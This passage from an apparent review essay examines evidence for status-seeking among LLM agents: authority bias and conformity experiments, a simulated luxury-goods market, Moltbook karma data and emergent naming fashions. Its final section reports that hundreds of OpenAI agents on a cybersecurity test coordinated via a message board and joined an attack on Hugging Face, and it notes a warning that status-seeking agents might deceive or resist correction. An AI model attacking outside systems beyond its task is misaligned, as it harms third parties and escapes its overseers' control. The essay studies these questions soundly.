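It's also unclear which agent's rank produced the gaps, because whenever a superior made the request, a subordinate answered it. The persuasion and compliance tests had no pairs of equals for comparison. The responders may have deferred to the speaker's rank, or they may have complied because they were playing subordinates, who are expected to do as they are told. Jobs like these also don't separate status from power. A principal can make trouble for a teacher who says no, and the gatekeeper in the software team can block the others' work without having earned anyone's respect.

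Vijjini and colleagues also tried telling the models how much authority bias to show. When they told GPT-5 to show none, the gap between superiors and subordinates almost vanished, but neither persuaded often. Superiors succeeded 1.8% of the time and subordinates 1.6%. The instruction made GPT-5 ignore nearly everyone's arguments rather than judge them on their merits. Qwen 2.5 7B, given the same instruction, still favoured superiors by 4.4 points.

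### Rank compared with numbers

An agent that defers to others in a group may be following the most senior member or the majority. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) compared the two in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. They gave four small open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, read the answers of six invented peers, without any reasons, and then answered again.

When three peers were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. Giving one of the six peers a title such as "research director" raised this to 20.6%. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer and none had a title, the rate was 62.9%, and adding a title raised it only to 65.0%. Unanimity therefore raised the rate about nine times as much as a title did in the divided group. This comparison may slightly understate the effect of a title, since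 the titled peer in the divided group may sometimes have backed the correct answer.

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 4% of its correct answers when its peers were divided and 96% when they were unanimous. Gemma 2 9B's rate varied much less. It rose from 10.5% with divided peers and no title to 16.2% with a single title, which was almost as large an effect as that of a unanimous group (18.4%).

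Qu and colleagues also increased the number of titled peers from one to five, while the remaining ordinary peers backed the opposite answer. The models switched to the titled peers' answer more often as their number grew, by about 30 points when that answer was right and 28 when it was wrong. This shows that the models did not distinguish titled peers who were right from those who were wrong. Each added titled peer also added a vote to its side, so the result doesn't show how much the titles themselves mattered. Measuring that would require keeping three peers on each side and changing only which peers have titles.

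People are sensitive to unanimity as well. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts that in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants went along with a group's obviously wrong answer about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. A group's influence also depends on who is in it. In a later version of the experiment, people conformed 58% of the time with a group they identified with and 8% of the time with outsiders.

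People may follow a majority because they assume the others are probably right, or because they want to be accepted or avoid social costs. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls these informational and normative conformity. Only normative conformity involves seeking standing. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, nothing in the prompt suggested that the peers would see the model's final answer, so the model had no approval to gain from them. The models may have treated agreement as evidence, although they reported slightly less confidence after joining a unanimous group than after changing their answers among divided peers.

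Some experiments tell agents to seek approval. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), most agents in a group discussion privately opposed a policy. Between 55% and 65% conformed, whether the group had 10 members or 40, but their prompts told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Agents can also converge without such a goal. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in *Science Advances* in which groups of agents reached a consensus by adopting the most popular opinion. Such a group can appear to be following a leader even though it has none.

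### Ranks that nobody assigned

Barkett warns that agents seeking status might deceive others or resist correction, but no agent in that experiment could seek status, because the prompt permanently fixed its rank before the first rating. Nor could an agent impress its partner by holding firm, because the partner never saw the final rating. The same limit applies to the titled agents in Choi and colleagues' conversations and to the principals and head chefs in North Carolina. They were responding to status, and their behaviour would look the same whether or not they wanted it.

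To find out whether agents want a higher rank, researchers would have to let them gain or lose rank. For instance, researchers could let agents give up points for the title of senior expert and check whether any still do so when the title brings no extra influence. Less directly, they could start agents as equals and watch whether ranks form. This can't prove that any agent sought a high rank, but it removes the instruction to behave like a superior or a subordinate.

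Groups without assigned ranks don't always develop them. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), agents chose their own roles for each task. As the groups grew from 4 agents to 64, the number of management layers rose only from one to two. The agents kept inventing new roles instead of settling into fixed positions, using more than 5,000 different role names in groups of eight. Many also stood aside when they thought they had little to add, which suggests they weren't competing for prominence. In one experiment, 38 of the 60 agents that didn't contribute had withdrawn by choice.

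Agents can also take on different roles without any of them ranking higher. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents decided whether to enter a bar. Some stayed outside until the end. Without being prompted, one agent became an encourager who urged the others to support each other, but nothing suggests that they deferred to it.

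*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) comes closer to showing a hierarchy that nobody assigned. A few agents attracted more of the others' attention, and their order changed with the theme of the conversation. However, the software let agents follow one another, showed everyone's scores and published a ranking. The paper acknowledges that these features may have created the hierarchy, and proposes running the same interaction without visible scores. The sessions were also too short to show whether the same agents kept returning to the top. On an unplanned message board in 2026, some agents did become coordinators without being given the title, but their work was much more extensive than rating film reviews.

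## How status symbols form in simulated societies

The agents in the experiments on rank could not raise their own standing. People often try to raise theirs with status signals, which are goods, acts or phrases they display because observers read them as marks of standing. Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a simulated society in which agents could buy such signals and see each other's. They wanted to know where status symbols come from and whether their cost matters much.

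### Two accounts of status signals

According to costly signalling theory, observers believe a display because it is hard to fake. The usual example from biology is the peacock's tail, which a weak bird could not sustain. Collins, in *Conspicuous consumption as a handicap*, points to an earlier economic model by Michael Spence that treats education as a signal of ability. Employers can rely on the signal only if education is harder for less able people.

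Suppose that being thought rich is worth 10 points to anyone. A watch costs a rich person the equivalent of 4 points and a poor person 15, because the poor person would have to miss the rent. Only the rich will buy it, so observers who take it as a sign of wealth are right. If the price falls until the watch costs a poor person only 8 points, everyone buys one and observers can no longer use it to tell who is rich. *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption* (Bagwell and Bernheim, 1996) describes markets where this reasoning leads to two kinds of brand. Budget brands sell for what they cost to make, and luxury brands that are no better sell for more to people who want to advertise their wealth.

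Cross and colleagues object that many signals, such as accents, slang and team colours, take almost no money or effort. Costly signalling also does not explain which signal a group will settle on. It can explain why a professional keeps wearing a tie once everyone expects one, but not why people expect a tie rather than a sash.

Their alternative comes from *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024). Leibo and colleagues argue that people act much as a language model writes, by taking in the situation and their memories and continuing with whatever someone like them would probably do. A convention is a pattern that people reproduce mainly because others have done so before, which Leibo and colleagues call the weight of precedent. If someone edited all of an agent's memories so that people greeted each other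 with "duck duck duck" instead of "hello", the agent would start using that greeting too. Approval and disapproval then strengthen some patterns and weaken others.

Leibo and colleagues also object that theories in which people maximise their status assume the wish for status without explaining where it comes from or when it should matter. Their own account doesn't need such a wish. An agent could buy a fashionable bag because similar people buy such bags, without trying to gain anything from being seen with one.

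Both accounts predict that agents will buy more status goods when others can see the goods, since even a costly signal works only if someone observes it. They differ on whether the cost matters.

### Five days of shopping and dating

The simulation had 50 buyers, all running on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. Each one played an invented resident of Los Angeles with a life history. Poor agents started with about $500 on average and rich ones with more than $100,000, and everyone owned one cheap item of clothing. Each of the five days had three phases:

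1. In the market, agents had five rounds to bid for food, gadgets, clothing and accessories, which ranged from street tacos to Rolex watches.
2. Each agent then went through three private events, such as something that happened at work. It ate if it had food, and otherwise learned that it was starving.
3. Each agent went on a "first date" with a new partner. The software described one item the partner was wearing, chosen at random from the partner's clothes and accessories. The two talked for 80 turns and then reflected on the date, and all of this went into their memories.

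A control group had only the 25 market rounds. A version with private events but no dates gave similar results, so the events alone did not change what agents bought. Cross and colleagues ran each condition ten times. The table shows the approximate share of agents' buying and bidding that went to high-end status goods.

| Share going to status goods | No dates | Dates | Dates, prices fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
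| Purchases, real brands | 21% | 35% | 48% |
| Bids, real brands | 12% | 31% | 45% |
| Purchases, invented brands | 18% | 29% | not reported |
| Bids, invented brands | 19% | 33% | not reported |

With real brands, dating raised the share of purchases by 14 percentage points and the share of bids by 19. Agents discussed fashion on 86% of the dates and mentioned a specific item on 49%, although nobody had told them to talk about their possessions. They rarely boasted, and many criticised consumerism instead. For example, one pair went from discussing a childhood trip to Disneyland to discussing late-stage capitalism.

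Seeing the goods may not have made the difference. People dress up for dates, so an agent playing a person with a date every evening might buy better clothes even if it never learned what anyone else was wearing. Cross and colleagues had no condition with dates but no descriptions of clothes, which would have separated the two explanations. They also didn't report whether agents thought better of partners who wore luxury goods, so we know that these goods became popular but not whether they brought their owners respect.

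### The doll that sold better as its price rose

A Veblen effect is demand that rises with price. It is named after Thorstein Veblen, who wrote about conspicuous consumption in 1899. Economists look for it by estimating price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity buyers want when the price rises by 1%. Elasticity is negative for most goods. In the simulation, it was −3.08 for food, −4.22 for gadgets and −6.64 for the more expensive clothing and accessories as a group.

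The exception was the Labubu, a plush monster doll that became an international craze in 2025. According to Cross and colleagues, it was not well known before the model's training data ended. In the runs with dates, its elasticity was +1.45, meaning demand was about 1.45% higher when the price was 1% higher. In the run they illustrate without dates, its price stayed low and flat.

One positive result among so many goods could be luck, since it only passed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Even if it is real, price and quantity can rise together without the higher price attracting buyers. For example, five agents might buy a doll for $40 on Monday. Many others see it on their dates that evening, and by Tuesday 15 agents would buy it at $40 and eight would still buy it at $80. If sellers then raise the price to $80, they sell eight. Comparing the two days gives an elasticity of about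 +0.7, but only because the doll became more popular overnight. On Tuesday, doubling the price drove away seven of the 15 buyers, an elasticity of about −0.9.

Cross and colleagues recognised this problem and ran another version in which prices could not rise above their starting level. Demand for luxury goods rose to 48% of purchases, when it should have fallen if agents wanted the goods because they were getting more expensive. They conclude that social spread, not the cost of the signal, drives demand, and that demand drives prices.

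The first two parts of this conclusion seem right, but the third is too strong. Even with prices fixed, a Chanel handbag cost far more than a poor agent could easily spend, so it could still work as a costly signal of wealth. Ordinary price sensitivity could also explain the extra purchases, since rising prices no longer put buyers off. To test the role of cost, the researchers could offer the same unfamiliar handbag for $20 in half of the runs and $2,000 in the other half. If agents only copy each other, the cheap bag should spread at least as well as the expensive one. If they want the bag as proof of wealth, rich agents should lose interest when everyone can afford it.

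Neither account explains some of the price changes well. In one run with dates, a Beanie Baby included as a cheap substitute for the Labubu rose from $9 to $200. A MacBook also became much more expensive in that run, although no agent ever saw one on a date. The most expensive status good differed from run to run, which does fit the idea that early accidents decide what becomes fashionable.

### Invented brands and paid-up critics

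Cross and colleagues replaced the goods with invented ones, such as the "Serrurier Juliette Handbag" and the "Auric Meridian Watch", to test whether the agents were only repeating what they had learned from human text about famous brands like Chanel and Rolex. Dating still raised the share of purchases by 11 points and the share of bids by 14, which knowledge of particular brands can't explain. These increases were slightly smaller than with real brands.

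However, the invented goods kept the price levels of the originals and had similar advertising. A model that has never encountered a Serrurier bag can still identify it as a luxury handbag from its French name, price and description. Its training data presumably also included many stories in which someone admires a bag on a date and then wants one. The control therefore removes associations with particular brands, but not learned patterns in how people treat fashionable things. Goods without any hint of luxury would be a harder test, especially if the ones agents saw first were chosen at random.

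The researchers then extended the simulation by five days and added "influencers", agents instructed to criticise mainstream luxury as inauthentic and praise a set of new goods, either "hipster" items or streetwear. In one run with hipster influencers, a vintage film camera attracted 54 bids on the tenth day, far more than any other item, and sold for between $3,150 and $6,100. In a streetwear run, a designer sneaker sold for up to $3,400. Hipster goods did not gain popularity when the influencers promoted streetwear, so novelty alone was not enough.

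Talk could therefore create a status symbol within days, but influencers' criticism had much less effect on an established one, the Chanel handbag, which still traded at $2,000 to $3,900. Cross and colleagues suggest that the agents still valued the handbag because of older memories of people admiring it.

### Signals that are not for sale

In the second part of the study, agents chose how to behave rather than what to buy. On a social media feed, they could repost a video likely to provoke moral outrage, repost something harmless such as cake decorating, or do nothing. They reposted the outrage video 29% of the time without dates and 42% with them, and the harmless video less than 3% of the time in both cases. Agents could also make a large donation under their own names, make a small anonymous one, or refuse. The share of agents who chose the large public donation rose from 26% to 35%.

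These figures look like image concern, but the experiment changed several things at once. In the version with dates, the software also showed agents how others had reacted to their choices. A donor might read that a friend had called the gift incredibly generous, and someone who reposted a political video might gain likes or lose a friend. Agents may have learned from these rewards and punishments rather than copied their partners. They also gave up little by donating, since this part of the study had no market where they could have spent the money on something else.

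Cross and colleagues also tested two deliberately trivial choices, the colour of a profile banner and what to put in coffee. For these, they compared the Los Angeles characters with a second group from Kerala in India. The Kerala agents chose a green banner more than 70% of the time even without dates, and more often with them. They mostly took cow's milk in their coffee, while the Los Angeles agents preferred oat milk or none. Dates moved the Los Angeles agents towards green banners and black coffee.

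The clear average shift towards green over ten runs suggests that the model already tended towards green for these characters, and that talking to others strengthened the tendency. Cross and colleagues instead take the result to show that a group's starting point decides which arbitrary convention it settles on. But if early accidents had decided the colour, different runs should have settled on different colours, and the shifts would tend to cancel out in the average.

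### The model and the character it plays

The same model chose oat milk when playing a Californian and cow's milk when playing a Keralan. A good simulation of people should show such differences, and the study aimed to produce one because its subject is human status symbols. The model's purchases may therefore reveal little about how it would act without an assigned persona. The agents were also playing people on first dates, where people notice clothes and try to impress.

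The software pushed the agents further in this direction. Before acting, each agent had to answer the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" An agent that has just seen three people with Labubus will naturally answer that people like it buy Labubus. The researchers deliberately built their theory into the agents, and the results show that agents built this way can produce fashions and soaring prices, but not that agents would reason the same way without this question.

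The choice of model may also matter. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a much simpler experiment with 13 models, including Gemma 3 27B. Agents picked four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, each agent could see how many recommendations every song already had, and these counts produced runaway hits. When the songs were listed in random order, the models' recommendations moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people's downloads had in an earlier experiment, though the people had listened to real music under somewhat different rules. Gemma 3 27B moved furthest in this condition. More capable models generally followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the songs were listed by popularity.

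These agents also had human characters, but no dates, prices or possessions. No agent could see who had recommended which song, so none could gain standing by choosing a popular one. If counts alone can turn a song into a hit, the spread of a handbag through 50 Gemma agents is weak evidence that any of them wanted status. The handbag result may also overstate how easily fashions would spread among newer models.

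### Fashions among agents that are not playing people

A convincing test would use agents without human personas and offer them items that are useful only for display. Acquiring the items would have to use up something the agents need for their work, such as computing time. To show status seeking, the agents would have to acquire more items when others could see them than when they were private, and the others would have to treat agents better for having them.

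In *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026), human players divided their income between money and decals whose only value came from comparison with others. Their spending on decals rose about one-for-one with their peers' average spending. The same game would be easy to run with agents, but agents that simply copied the average would produce the same pattern, so the experiment would also need a version with hidden decals.

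No such experiment with agents seems to exist yet, but one natural case comes fairly close. In June 2026, OpenAI agents taking a timed test began leaving notes for each other on a public wiki, which prompted them for a username. Nothing in the test specified what names to use. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 1,201 of these names, such as "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The names contained 4,128 word-like pieces in total, but only 256 distinct ones.

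The fashionable name pieces changed within days. "Watcher" was common on 17 June, "Feb" on the 18th, and "Scout" and "OECD" on the 20th. If about two in ten of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. Older names had much less influence.

De Marzo and colleagues reproduced this with a model that leaves out prestige. Each newcomer builds a name from three pieces. Each piece has a 93% chance of being copied from the last 30 names and is otherwise new, so about one name in five contains a new piece (1 − 0.93³ = 0.196). The model produced 252 different pieces and used the most common one 477 times, compared with 432 times on the wiki. The researchers had chosen the 7% rate of invention to match these two totals, so the better evidence is that the model also matched how often agents used pieces of intermediate popularity.

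This doesn't rule out prestige. Agents might have copied useful contributors slightly more than others, or liked "OpenAI" and "Research" because they sounded official, and the overall counts could look much the same. But the counts can be explained without prestige, and agents gave nothing up to take a new name. Agents that aren't playing people can evidently develop fashions that aren't necessarily status symbols.

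In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put groups of six GPT or DeepSeek agents in small economies for 25 days, without telling them what social or economic strategy to follow. Agents earned energy by solving cybersecurity tasks, spent a little of it on every call to the model, and dropped out if they ran out. They also elected an officeholder, who in most groups decided who got the work.

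In four groups, the researchers made energy purely symbolic, so that running out no longer mattered. Gifts and loans almost disappeared, but the agents still held 89 contested elections. Winning no longer helped an agent stay in the simulation, so this looks a little like seeking a position for its own sake. However, the winner still controlled the work, and the agents may have treated their displayed energy balance as a score. In six other groups, the winner had no say over the work, but agents went through the same elections even though campaigning used energy they needed. The elections were built into the software, so the agents may have just been following the procedure. They also had no goods to show off, so nothing in these economies could become a status symbol.

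## Karma and followers on social networks of agents

The simulated societies had a few dozen agents at most and lasted days. Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents that launched in late January 2026, soon had tens of thousands of active agents. Much as on Reddit, agents write posts in topic communities, comment, and vote posts and comments up or down. People are supposed only to watch. Each agent has a public score called karma, which goes up by 1 for each upvote it receives and down by 1 for each downvote, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). Agents can also follow one another, and according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the homepage had a leaderboard based on karma.

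The agents typically ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on the owner's computer and prompts a language model at regular intervals. A file called SOUL.md, which the owner can edit, sets out the agent's personality and principles. Moltbook supplied a checklist that the agent downloaded and followed at each visit. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes the usual routine as checking the feed, perhaps commenting and perhaps posting. These files encouraged something close to reputation-building. OpenClaw's SOUL.md included the line "earn trust through competence", and Moltbook's instructions included "be the friend who shows up". An agent could therefore appear to care about its standing just by following them.

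Agents rarely downvoted each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted about 3.2 million upvotes on posts and 19,340 downvotes. The ten accounts that wrote the most material labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious by an automated classifier received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Moltbook's operators moderated mainly through spam flags, posting limits and rules in the instruction files, so a bad reputation barely lowered an agent's karma.

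Most agents didn't stay long. The homepage at one point displayed a count of more than 2.8 million agents, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 120,811 that had posted between 27 January and 9 March. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had stopped at least two days before the end of that period. Meta later bought the site. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) counted 3,479 authors between 19 April and 3 May. The busiest tenth wrote 78.1% of the posts.

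### How much people directed the agents

Any conclusion about what agents wanted on Moltbook depends on who decided what to post, and in the first week that could have been almost anyone. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts that researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database open to the public and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. Reporters at 404 Media found that people could also post directly as any agent. Moltbook then went offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's access key.

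Li tried to use the timing of posts to estimate how many agents people were directing. An agent that wakes every four hours should post at fairly even intervals unless a person prompts it by hand. For each of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed the 15.3% of agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

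These labels can be wrong. On 5 February, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook told agents to visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every half hour for two days would score about 1.1, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced even if no person had intervened. Scripts can also act at irregular intervals. Of the 100 most active agents still running in March, 99 had irregular timing, and many typically acted more than once a minute, which is too fast for a person.

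Li mainly tests the method using the shutdown. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But every agent needed a new key from its owner, so the irregular agents may simply have had more attentive owners.

Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction either. An owner can write "get as much karma as possible" into SOUL.md once and leave the agent alone for weeks. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see these instructions.

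Some evidence of human direction is clearer. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data up to 5 February, nearly all of them on a single day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. Perhaps the most open bid for karma was a set of 118 posts reading "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans", all from accounts with very irregular timing.

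Zerhoudi and colleagues are more confident that each agent had its own owner. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all of them to just one, and concluded that there were no bot farms. However, 71.1% of those X accounts had neither a biography nor a profile picture of their own, and the median account had no followers. People who opened spare accounts to register more agents would leave the same pattern.

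It is therefore safest to treat an agent's karma as earned jointly by the agent and its owner. A few busy accounts can also make a habit look typical of the whole community. In the posts that Cha and Kim coded, for example, two accounts made 44% of the strong claims about AI agents as a group.

### Inequality without anyone seeking votes

Attention on Moltbook was extremely unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one member has almost everything. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, analysed 20,040 posts from 28 January to 8 February and found a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes, compared with 0.601 for the number of posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of the upvotes over the first 40 days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human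 Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the inequality came more from who received attention than from how often particular pairs of agents interacted.

A distribution like this can arise even if the agents don't compete. Suppose two equally good agents, A and B, start with one vote each, and each new vote goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far, as might happen if a feed shows popular authors more often. The first new vote is equally likely to go to either agent. If A gets it, A leads by 2 to 1 and has a two in three chance of getting the next. After two new votes, the score can be 3–1, 2–2 or 1–3, each with a probability of one third.

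Every possible split remains equally likely, however many votes follow. After 98 new votes, A has between 1 and 99 of the 100 votes. A has at least 75 votes in 25 of these 99 cases, and B has at least 75 in another 25, so the chance that one of them ends with at least three quarters of the votes is 50/99, or about half. If every new vote were an independent coin toss, the chance would be less than one in a million. The shares also stabilize as votes accumulate, so luck with the first few votes can become a lasting lead.

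Moltbook probably worked in a similar way. Its feeds ranked posts by score, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found no better predictor of whether a post would get any response than its author's karma. They cite an experiment on a human site in which one upvote from the experimenters made further upvotes 32% more likely. In Price and colleagues' data, accounts that joined early had many more upvotes, but they had also had more time to collect them.

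The highest karma scores may not reflect votes. The top agent in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had about 235,000 karma but had written only four posts. No post on the site had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could account for at most about 31,000 karma. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows karma scores of up to 14.6 million, more than three times all the upvotes that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted on posts and comments together. Deleted content might explain some of the gap, but manipulation or a recording error seems more likely.

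If agents on Moltbook were competing for karma, most of them missed an easy way to get it. The site's instructions suggested a few topics, such as something the agent had helped its human with that day. Posts that Li matched to these suggestions received 38 upvotes on average, compared with 8 for other posts, but made up only 2.5% of the total. The agents may not have known how well such posts did, and many of the other posts were spam not written to win votes.

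### Whether karma brings followers

*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026), which appeared after Meta's purchase, examined 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. Follower count had a correlation of 0.43 with karma and 0.25 with post count. Squaring these figures shows that, taken separately, karma could account for 18% of the variation in followers and post count for 6%.

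Ting and colleagues conclude that karma is a sign of trust, and that agents prefer to follow others with a proven record rather than those that merely post a lot. The correlations can't establish this, because an older account has had more time to collect both karma and followers, and a post near the top of the feed can bring both at once. To test for trust, researchers could change the karma displayed beside an agent's name and check whether more agents follow it.

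Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between karma and followers (0.001) or between karma and activity (0.05). Their sample of 108,490 agent profiles was much larger than Ting and colleagues', but this kind of correlation is very sensitive to extreme values. A few accounts with huge scores and hardly any followers could hide a moderate relationship among the rest. Ting and colleagues' sample also left out profiles that hadn't posted.

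Follower numbers may also depend on when they were collected. Until 25 February, Moltbook instructed agents to be "VERY selective" about whom they followed, and it then relaxed this advice. Numbers from before and after that date therefore reflect different instructions as well as any preference the agents had.

Agents with a lot of karma did not necessarily have lasting influence. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ranked agents each day with PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from agents that attract attention themselves. The top agents changed from day to day. The researchers also posted questions asking which users were influential. The replies didn't converge on shared leaders, and some referred to things that didn't exist.

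These findings are compatible with the extreme inequality in votes, because karma accumulates while a daily ranking resets each day. An agent can keep a very high score long after others have stopped replying to it. But if the other agents can't say who is influential, a high score is weak evidence of status.

### What agents did after a popular post

Feng and colleagues report the strongest evidence that agents responded to votes. Their dataset covers 148,335 agents and more than a million posts from 27 January to 28 February. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. Among agents in the upper half by karma, the average share ranged from about 60% at the top to about 35% near the middle. They conclude that agents, especially those with high karma, posted more after a popular post.

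The comparison needs a baseline. Suppose that votes have no effect, and that an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its n posts. On average, the share of posts that come after it is then

(n − 1) / 2n.

If an agent's most popular post were equally likely to be any of its posts, the expected share of its posts coming after that one would be 33% for an agent with three posts, 43% for one with seven (the average in the dataset) and 47.5% for one with 20. Only the agents with the most karma clearly exceeded these figures, possibly because each post came to receive less attention. After agents began visiting every 30 minutes, the number of posts grew so quickly that the share receiving any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. If upvotes per post fell in the same way, an agent that stayed active all month would tend to have its most popular post early and most of its posts later.

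Feng and colleagues also found that agents drifted from the personas in their profiles. They measured how similar in meaning each post was to the agent's description of itself. Average similarity fell from 0.345 before the most popular post to 0.256 after it, and 71.0% of the 9,214 agents in this analysis moved away from their persona.

The study had no comparison group of agents without a popular post, and some drift would probably have happened anyway. In a separate analysis of posts and comments, average similarity fell from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by its seventh, whether or not it had received many votes. New agents often introduce themselves, so their first posts are likely to resemble their profiles.

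A craze for creating tokens may explain much of the rest. Short commands to create tokens made up 57.2% of all posts in the dataset, and agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. If the analysis included these commands, an agent that started posting them after its most popular post would appear to post far more and abandon its persona, even if votes had not influenced it.

The study by Li and colleagues has a better control. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the successful ones. For example, if posts about memory did well and posts about poetry did badly, an agent chasing votes should write more about memory. To find out what would happen by chance, they shuffled the scores among the first ten posts and repeated the calculation.

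The real and shuffled scores gave almost the same results, so agents did not noticeably move towards what had earned them votes. However, the test only includes agents with many posts, and it can't detect an agent that posts more often, or at a better time of day, without changing its subject. More than half of all posts also received no upvotes, so the top and bottom three may often have differed little in score.

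Both studies used data from Moltbook's first weeks, so timing is unlikely to explain why they disagree. Feng and colleagues measured how much agents posted and how far they moved from their profiles, while Li and colleagues measured whether agents moved towards more popular content. An agent could move away from its profile without moving towards content that wins votes. The shuffled comparison is more informative about whether agents seek reputation because it connects the change in content to the reward.

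Changes to Moltbook's instructions had much more visible effects than votes did. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to compare activity before and after each change.

| Date | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | 32.9 actions on the first day | 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | 24,055 such posts a day there | 4,167 |
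| About 1 March | "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 |

The new limits on first-day activity almost certainly caused most of that drop, since they barely changed the number of posts per new agent and mainly reduced comments, which agents had previously made in large numbers. However, the site was also changing quickly for other reasons, and no group of agents kept the old instructions for comparison.

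The checklist may also explain why votes had so little effect. Until about 1 March, it had no step for checking replies to the agent's own posts, so many agents may never have learned how others received their posts. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the post's author never commented. If an agent wanted a good reputation and knew that it had an audience, it would presumably have taken more interest in that audience.

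The new checklist made replying to activity on the agent's own posts the first priority. But in the four days of data after the change, post authors took part in 12.7% of threads, compared with 13.1% before. The checklist also told agents to upvote anything they enjoyed, and the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents ignore general advice but follow explicit steps. These results suggest that agents didn't always follow explicit steps either, at least at first.

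### Testing whether agents seek karma

Brach and colleagues found that karma was among the main topics agents wrote about in the first 12 days. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) labelled one of its 150 topics "Agents Observing Sentience to Seek Karma Reinforcement". But an agent gives up very little by writing about karma, so what it does after a reward would be better evidence of whether it seeks karma.

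A simple comparison of an agent's posts before and after a success can mislead because of regression to the mean. An agent's most upvoted post usually did well partly because of luck or an unusual subject. The next few posts will tend to be more ordinary and score lower, even if the agent ignores votes. A researcher could mistake this change for a reaction to the upvotes.

An owner who sees their agent's post become popular may also rewrite SOUL.md to get more of the same. The agent's posts would then move towards what earned votes, but the owner would be the one seeking karma. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), researchers asked owners whether they had changed how they guided their agents. A dated log of every edit to SOUL.md would be more reliable than owners' memories.

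Researchers could deal with regression to the mean by giving upvotes at random. *Good Question!* (2026) reports such an experiment with people on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. One anonymous upvote made users 6.3% more likely to ask another question within four weeks and 12.9% more likely to answer someone else's. The upvote also made the question more prominent and slightly raised the user's reputation score, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of approval from the effects of a larger audience or a higher score.

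With agents, researchers could separate the effect of seeing upvotes from the effect of the larger audience that upvotes bring. They could run a few hundred identical agents with fixed instructions on a copy of the site and upvote a random half of their posts. Some agents would see the upvotes in their next prompt, while for others the upvotes would only move the post up the feed. If only the agents that saw the upvotes changed their behavior, a larger audience couldn't explain the change.

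The experiment would also need to make agents give something up to seek karma. Researchers could limit each agent to three posts a day, give it a task from its owner that needed all three, and check whether agents that had seen upvotes used some of their posts to seek more upvotes instead. They could then keep karma public but stop it from affecting the feed or anything else the agent receives. An agent that wanted karma only for the extra readers should go back to its owner's task once it learned of the change.

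## How leaders arose among agents on an unplanned message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had set to work separately on a cybersecurity test discovered they could leave messages for one another. Over the next five days, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Unlike Moltbook, this message board had no votes, follower counts or leaderboard, and its agents had no owners who could tell them to seek votes or followers. Nobody had labelled the agents senior or junior, whereas experimenters did so in the studies of assigned rank. Nearly all the agents ran on the same unreleased OpenAI model, so differences in character can hardly explain why a few came to direct the others.

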